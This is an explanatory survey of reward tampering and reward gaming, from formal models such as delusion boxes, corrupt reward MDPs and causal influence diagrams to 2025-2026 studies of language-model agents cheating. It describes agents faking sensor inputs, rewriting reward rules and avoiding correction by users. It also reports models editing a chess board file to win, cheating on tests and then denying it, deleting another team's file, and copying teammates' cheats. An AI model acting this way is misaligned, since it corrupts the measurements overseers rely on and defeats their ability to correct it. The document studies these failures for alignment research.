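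*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *tampering* from *gaming*. An agent that tampers changes either the rule that calculates its reward or the information that the rule receives. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. An agent that games its reward leaves the rule and its inputs alone, but finds an outcome that the rule scores too highly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles hitting the same targets while losing every race. The game counted the hits correctly, but the designers wanted the boat to win. A better scoring rule would have solved that problem, but it wouldn't help with the car, because even a perfect rule gives the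 wrong reward when its information is false.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an extreme form of tampering. Their agent can build a *delusion box*, which replaces the agent's sensor input with a virtual world of its own design. If the agent's reward depends on seeing diamonds, it can program the box to show diamonds forever.

Suppose an agent that collects real diamonds receives an average reward of 0.3 per step. Building the box takes 20 steps without reward, after which the agent receives 1 per step. Over n steps, collecting diamonds yields 0.3n and building the box yields n − 20, so the box yields more in any run of 29 steps or more. If real diamonds are harder to collect, they yield less per step, and the box becomes the better choice in shorter runs.

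The box also stops the agent from seeing its surroundings. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has some reason to keep its camera accurate if its reward depends on the same images it uses to steer. It loses that reason if the reward depends on a separate camera, because it can then fool that camera and still see where it is going.

### Rewards that may be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* models all such errors with a *corrupt reward MDP*. This is an ordinary MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, plus a *corruption function* C. In a state s with true reward r(s), the agent observes

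r̂(s) = C(s, r(s)).

For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. In most other states, the observed and true rewards are the same. The agent's regret counts only true rewards. The model doesn't distinguish tampering from gaming, since it fits both the boat race and the shower.

If the designer can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, no agent can do well. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a state whose true reward was r(s) has a true reward of 1 − r(s), and the corruption function makes the observed rewards the same as in the original. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true returns over t steps in the two worlds add up to t.

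Let M and m be the highest and lowest returns that any policy can get in the first world, and let G be the agent's return there. Its regret in the first world is M − G. In the mirror world, the best possible return is t − m and the agent gets t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. In the worst case, then, even the best policy has at least half as much regret as the worst policy. The house robot may suspect that the shower's reward is false, but it has just as much reason to suspect the reward it observes for baking cakes.

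An agent can do badly even under assumptions that seem helpful. Suppose it knows that certain states are safe from corruption and that only a few of the others are corrupt. Suppose also that it can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful. In some problems that meet these conditions, an agent that maximises observed reward still loses an average of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, it loses 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones does no better, because it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state and so never gets evidence against a corrupt state that shows a high reward.

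The paper's main remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from somewhere else. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and the agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. Now suppose the agent can observe both states' rewards from each state, and both times it observes 0 for the first and 1 for the second. These values must be right, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

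If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can determine a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q states and taking the majority answer. With two corrupt states, observing from five is enough, since at least three of them give the true value. Observing from a single state is enough if the agent knows that state is not corrupt. If every state's reward is observable in one of these ways, the agent's average regret per step falls to zero in the long run. The agent could get this information by watching people act, from stories about what people value, or from occasional careful human evaluations.

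The majority vote works only if the errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the information. For example, a robot that gets garbled messages in the shower can check them in the kitchen. But if every judge sees the same incomplete log, additional judges will repeat the same mistake, and the vote will not remove the resulting deceptive inflation.

An agent without extra information can limit the damage by choosing at random among states that look good. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9 and at most five states are corrupt. At least 95 of the 100 really are worth 0.9 or more, so a random choice among the 100 earns at least 0.855 on average. An agent that picks the state with the highest observed reward might end up in a corrupt state worth nothing. Choosing at random works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

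### Where the incentive to tamper arises

A *causal influence diagram* shows which parts of the world an agent could have a reason to change. It represents the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

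Everitt and colleagues apply this to a small grid in which an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area. Let A be the agent's action, S the resulting state, O the camera's picture and R the reward. The diagram also needs a variable Θᴼ for how the camera shows the state, and a variable Θᴿ for the rule that calculates the reward.

| Chain of arrows | Example |
|---|---|
| A → S → O → R | Push a diamond into the goal area |
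| A → Θᴼ → O → R | Tape a picture of a diamond to the lens |
| A → Θᴿ → R | Change what the rule rewards |

Only the chain through S involves doing the task. An arrow means that one thing *may* affect another, so a diagram can prove that an agent has no reason to tamper but can't prove that it has one. In this grid, though, the agent does have a reason, because it gets the most reward by covering the lens with pictures of diamonds and then going to the goal area. In another version, the rule gives +1 or −1 for each diamond and each rock, and the agent can switch the signs. Its best policy is to set both to +1 and collect everything.

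### Letting the present goal judge future plans

An agent gains nothing by changing its reward rule if it evaluates plans with its current rule. It predicts the future each plan leads to and scores that future with the current rule. If that rule penalises rocks, a future full of rocks scores badly, even if the agent would by then have a rule that rewards them.

This can also make the agent resist correction. In one version of the grid, the rule mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and a visit to the user corrects it. An agent that considers how a new rule would change its later behaviour avoids the user, because after the correction it would stop collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative agent that plans as if its current rule would govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or tamper with the rule, so it accepts the correction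 and collects diamonds. A designer has to decide whether having the agent protect its rule from accidents matters more than letting people change it.

The result for the alternative agent assumes that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can read the rule, the agent may have a reason to change it, perhaps to convince them that it will cooperate.

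An agent that takes control of its own reward is commonly said to be *wireheading*. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay on how to specify goals for AI systems, calls the temptation to do this the "easy problem of wireheading". Having the agent judge future plans by its present goal solves this problem. A harder one arises when the goal itself refers to people, such as "do what the user would like", because the agent can then satisfy its present goal by manipulating the user. One response is to have the agent seek approval for each action separately, without planning to raise later approval. But such an agent still needs a trustworthy model of what people approve of, and it may be less capable than one that plans ahead.

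Everitt and colleagues consider agents that treat people's feedback as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal. Under suitable assumptions, such an agent has reason to influence the feedback only to make it more informative. This is mostly desirable, but the agent might interrogate the user by force. The designer must also specify how feedback relates to the goal, because the agent never observes true rewards and so can't learn the relation from data. Another kind of agent pursues the goal that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy.

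This does not stop the agent from tampering with the camera. If the present rule scores pictures, it gives full marks to a future in which pictures of diamonds cover the lens. The rule has to score the agent's beliefs about the state instead, as Hibbard proposed. An agent that has seen the diamonds and then tapes pictures over its lens still believes that the diamonds are where it left them, so the pictures don't raise its score. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this removes the incentive to tamper with the inputs if the rule uses a correct interpretation of the agent's beliefs and observations sometimes reveal how the task is going.

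### An apricot on a plate

Programming such a rule is hard when the agent has learned its own model of the world, so designers would like to teach the goal by example. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses how to train an agent to put an apricot on a plate. The agent has a camera, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. At first, the agent can get the reward only by supplying an apricot. A more capable agent might make a convincing fake, press the button itself, or alter the button's signal.

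The article turns this into a test. During training, the designer limits the strength of the agent's actions so that only real apricots produce the reward. The designer then removes the limit, which gives the agent both easier ways to get the reward and better ways to get apricots.

Suppose the limited agent takes ten steps to fetch an apricot, so in 100 steps it delivers 10 apricots and gets 10 rewards. Without the limit, it can fetch an apricot in five steps or make a wax one, which earns the same reward, in two steps. In 100 steps, an agent that maximises reward now gets 50 rewards and delivers no apricots, while an agent that wants apricots delivers 20. The two agents behaved identically in training. An agent that stopped learning after training would also avoid the wax, but the test requires the agent to get better at supplying apricots as its abilities grow.

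A measure of alignment that covers only the training period would miss the difference. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, define misalignment as

E[ |E[u | h] − ũ(h)| ],

where h is everything the agent has observed and done, u is the designer's true utility and ũ is the agent's own, both on a common scale. The outer average is over the histories that the agent's actual behaviour produces. If the agent's utility is the number of rewards, its misalignment is zero while every reward comes with an apricot, and becomes large once the agent starts making wax ones.

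Arbital suggests two ways to pass the test. One is to give the agent a causal model of the world and point it at the right cause of its observations. The other is to widen the agent's abilities in stages and tell it whenever it has obtained a reward in a fake way. The designer then stops telling it and checks whether it has learned to avoid fakes in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky comments in the article that this second agent might learn only to avoid interfering with the button. If somebody else interfered with the button, an agent that had identified the apricot as its goal would be more likely to keep supplying apricots.

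### Learning to recognise a real sandwich

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists the open research problem of how to build systems that reliably pursue goals about their environment instead of about their sensor data. Its example is a system that should put a sandwich in a room and has a camera, a scale and a person with a button. A larger set of sensors is harder to fool, but a sufficiently capable system may be able to fool all of them at once.

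They suggest using a learned representation φ, which summarises each state of the system's world model as a short list of numbers. A person puts a real sandwich in the room, and the system records the resulting state as the goal G. The utility of any other state S is then

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²,

so the system does best when its summary of the world is as close as possible to its summary of G.

Whether this works depends on how the system learns φ. Suppose the system puts a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricks the person into pressing the button. Its sensors now report what they would report for a real sandwich. But if the camera moved, it would show the picture was flat. If the system learns φ by predicting future observations under many possible actions, it has to represent the two situations differently, and the trick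 gets a low utility.

A delusion box defeats this method, because the system can program it to respond to every action just as the real room would. In Kosoy's terms, the real sandwich and the box are the same instrumental state, so no reward on instrumental states can distinguish them. To distinguish them, the system would also have to use its past. Just before it entered the box, it could still have looked and found no sandwich, so its summary was far from φ(G). Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring φ to change slowly. If the summary was 10 units from φ(G) and can move at most 1 unit per step, it is still at least 9 units away one step after the system enters the box.

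This delays the problem but may not solve it. After ten steps in the box, the summary could reach φ(G) without exceeding the speed limit, and training φ to predict observations would push the summary toward that value. Taylor and colleagues present the idea as a research direction that still needs a formal statement and experiments.

### What the learned goal refers to

Even with a good world model, the agent may learn the wrong goal from its examples. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* considers a teacher who shows an AI system strawberries through a webcam. The teacher means the strawberries that cause the images, but the system could equally conclude that the goal is the pattern of pixels. It could then achieve its goal by putting a photograph of a strawberry in front of the webcam.

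*Stable Pointers to Value II* uses the example of building bridges to compare three ways of teaching a goal. One is to train a classifier on observations, with recordings of fake bridges as negative examples. But nobody can anticipate every kind of fake, especially if the rest of the system keeps improving while the classifier stays fixed.

The classifier can instead take the agent's model of the world as its input. The agent might then reject a new kind of fake because no bridge exists. But "what people labelled as a bridge" always fits the training labels at least as well as "a bridge" does. If the labellers mistook one fake for a bridge in 1,000 examples, the intended concept fits 99.9% of the labels and the unintended one fits 100%. More negative examples can't rule out the unintended concept, because it agrees with every label by definition.

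The essay's remaining option is to ask people about the hypotheses, for instance by having them classify imaginary cases. If people say that a bridge in a world with no labellers is still a bridge, the agent can reject the unintended concept. But this requires translating the agent's model into human terms, as in eliciting latent knowledge.

An exact translation may not exist, because people's values concern things in their own mental models, which need not match anything in the agent's model. John Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. For example, a gardener may want healthy soil, while a gardening robot's model contains only moisture, nitrogen and bacteria. Many combinations of these could count as healthy, and the gardener may never have thought about most of them. The gardener may also care about something that doesn't exist, such as a made-up toxin from an advertisement, in which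 case no variable in an accurate model corresponds to it.

One hopeful reply is that different minds may form similar concepts. According to the forum post *Half-baked idea*, Wentworth holds that all reasoning systems converge on the same abstractions, which would make it easy to find the one people mean. The post makes the weaker assumption that people mostly care about things they can easily interact with in daily life. It proposes giving the agent some typical properties of these things, such as their sizes and speeds, and having it look for the world model that contains the most variables with those properties. A commenter objects that the agent might attribute the properties to atoms or individual cells. The post is informal and doesn't settle how to limit the complexity of the models. Without such a limit, an agent could make almost any model fit.

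### When the agent's model changes

An agent that improves its model may face the ontological crisis that de Blanc described. Suppose an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it replaces classical physics with quantum physics in its model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it has to work out what its goal now means.

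De Blanc proposes translating the goal by finding the best match between the two models. For each state in the new model, the match gives a probability for each state in the old one. A good match lets each model predict the other's transitions and observations as accurately as possible.

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five cells. The algorithm matches the two ends correctly, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. It maps the new middle cell about equally to the second and third cells of the old model. If the original goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the agent would now count standing in the middle cell as about half a success. The designer might disagree, but the two models provide no basis for deciding whether that is right. The method also becomes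 impractical for large models.

Changing an agent's model can also change its reward if the reward depends on its beliefs. Suppose the reward depends on the first number in the agent's belief state, which is the probability that the task is complete. If a new model lists the same two states in the opposite order, a 90% belief that the task is complete is treated as 10%. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that anticipates such changes may have a reason to keep its old model, even if the new one is more accurate. An agent can avoid this incentive by planning as if it will keep its current model. *Stable Pointers to Value II* suggests retraining the classifier on the original examples whenever the model changes. This keeps the goal connected to the examples, but it also keeps any ambiguity in their labels.

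### Whether trained agents pursue the score

These arguments concern agents that calculate how to get the most reward. Turner objected that training need not produce such agents, so we need evidence of whether trained agents tamper. Some recent results show language-model agents altering the record of an outcome. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to win at chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 never won a normal game, but it hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted to hack the environment in 36% of its runs. Editing the file is tampering because the file then showed a winning position that the model hadn't reached by playing chess.

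In August 2026, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI agents that had misbehaved during a security test seemed mainly interested in how the test scored them. This is evidence that the agents attended to the score, but not in itself that they tampered with it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked. "Cheating" can cover both tampering and gaming, so this result doesn't show how common either is.

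The same applies to a larger comparison from December 2026. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives the figures for the Claude models and Grok.

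| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The range suggests that training capable agents does not inevitably make them cheat often. But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the rate combines tampering with the scorer, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and exceeding the agent's permissions. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. This was not tampering, because the agent did free up the space, but the instruction had left out something the user cared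 about.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* counts these behaviours separately in 3,607 reports from users of AI agents. It classifies 45 reports (1.2%) as tampering with tests, 87 (2.4%) as faking a metric and 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking, while 1,566 (43.4%) involve an overeager agent. A language model classified the reports, nobody verified them, and a report can belong to several categories. Users are more likely to notice a missing file than an altered test, so the true rate of tampering may be higher.

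The clearest evidence about what makes agents cheat comes from Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. Unlike the boat, they had explicit instructions not to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. The cheats Vaid measured left the test unchanged, so they are gaming and not tampering.

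When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate depended strongly on what they knew about the scoring. With no earlier work to look at, 30 of 68 agents cheated if their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Among agents in teams, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work.

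However, agents didn't cheat only to get their work accepted. Most still copied a cheat when the record showed it had been rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one. Vaid suggests that agents also imitate a teammate's code because it shows them a method that works. The models' weights were fixed throughout, so the experiments show how the models respond to information about scoring, not whether training had made the score their goal.

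The habit didn't always carry over to new work. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

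Warning agents about the fault also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. This fell to 12 when an honest agent warned the others about the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. Once the record showed an accepted cheat, a warning had much less effect, and 82% of agents still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results don't show how often such a chain would start in ordinary use.
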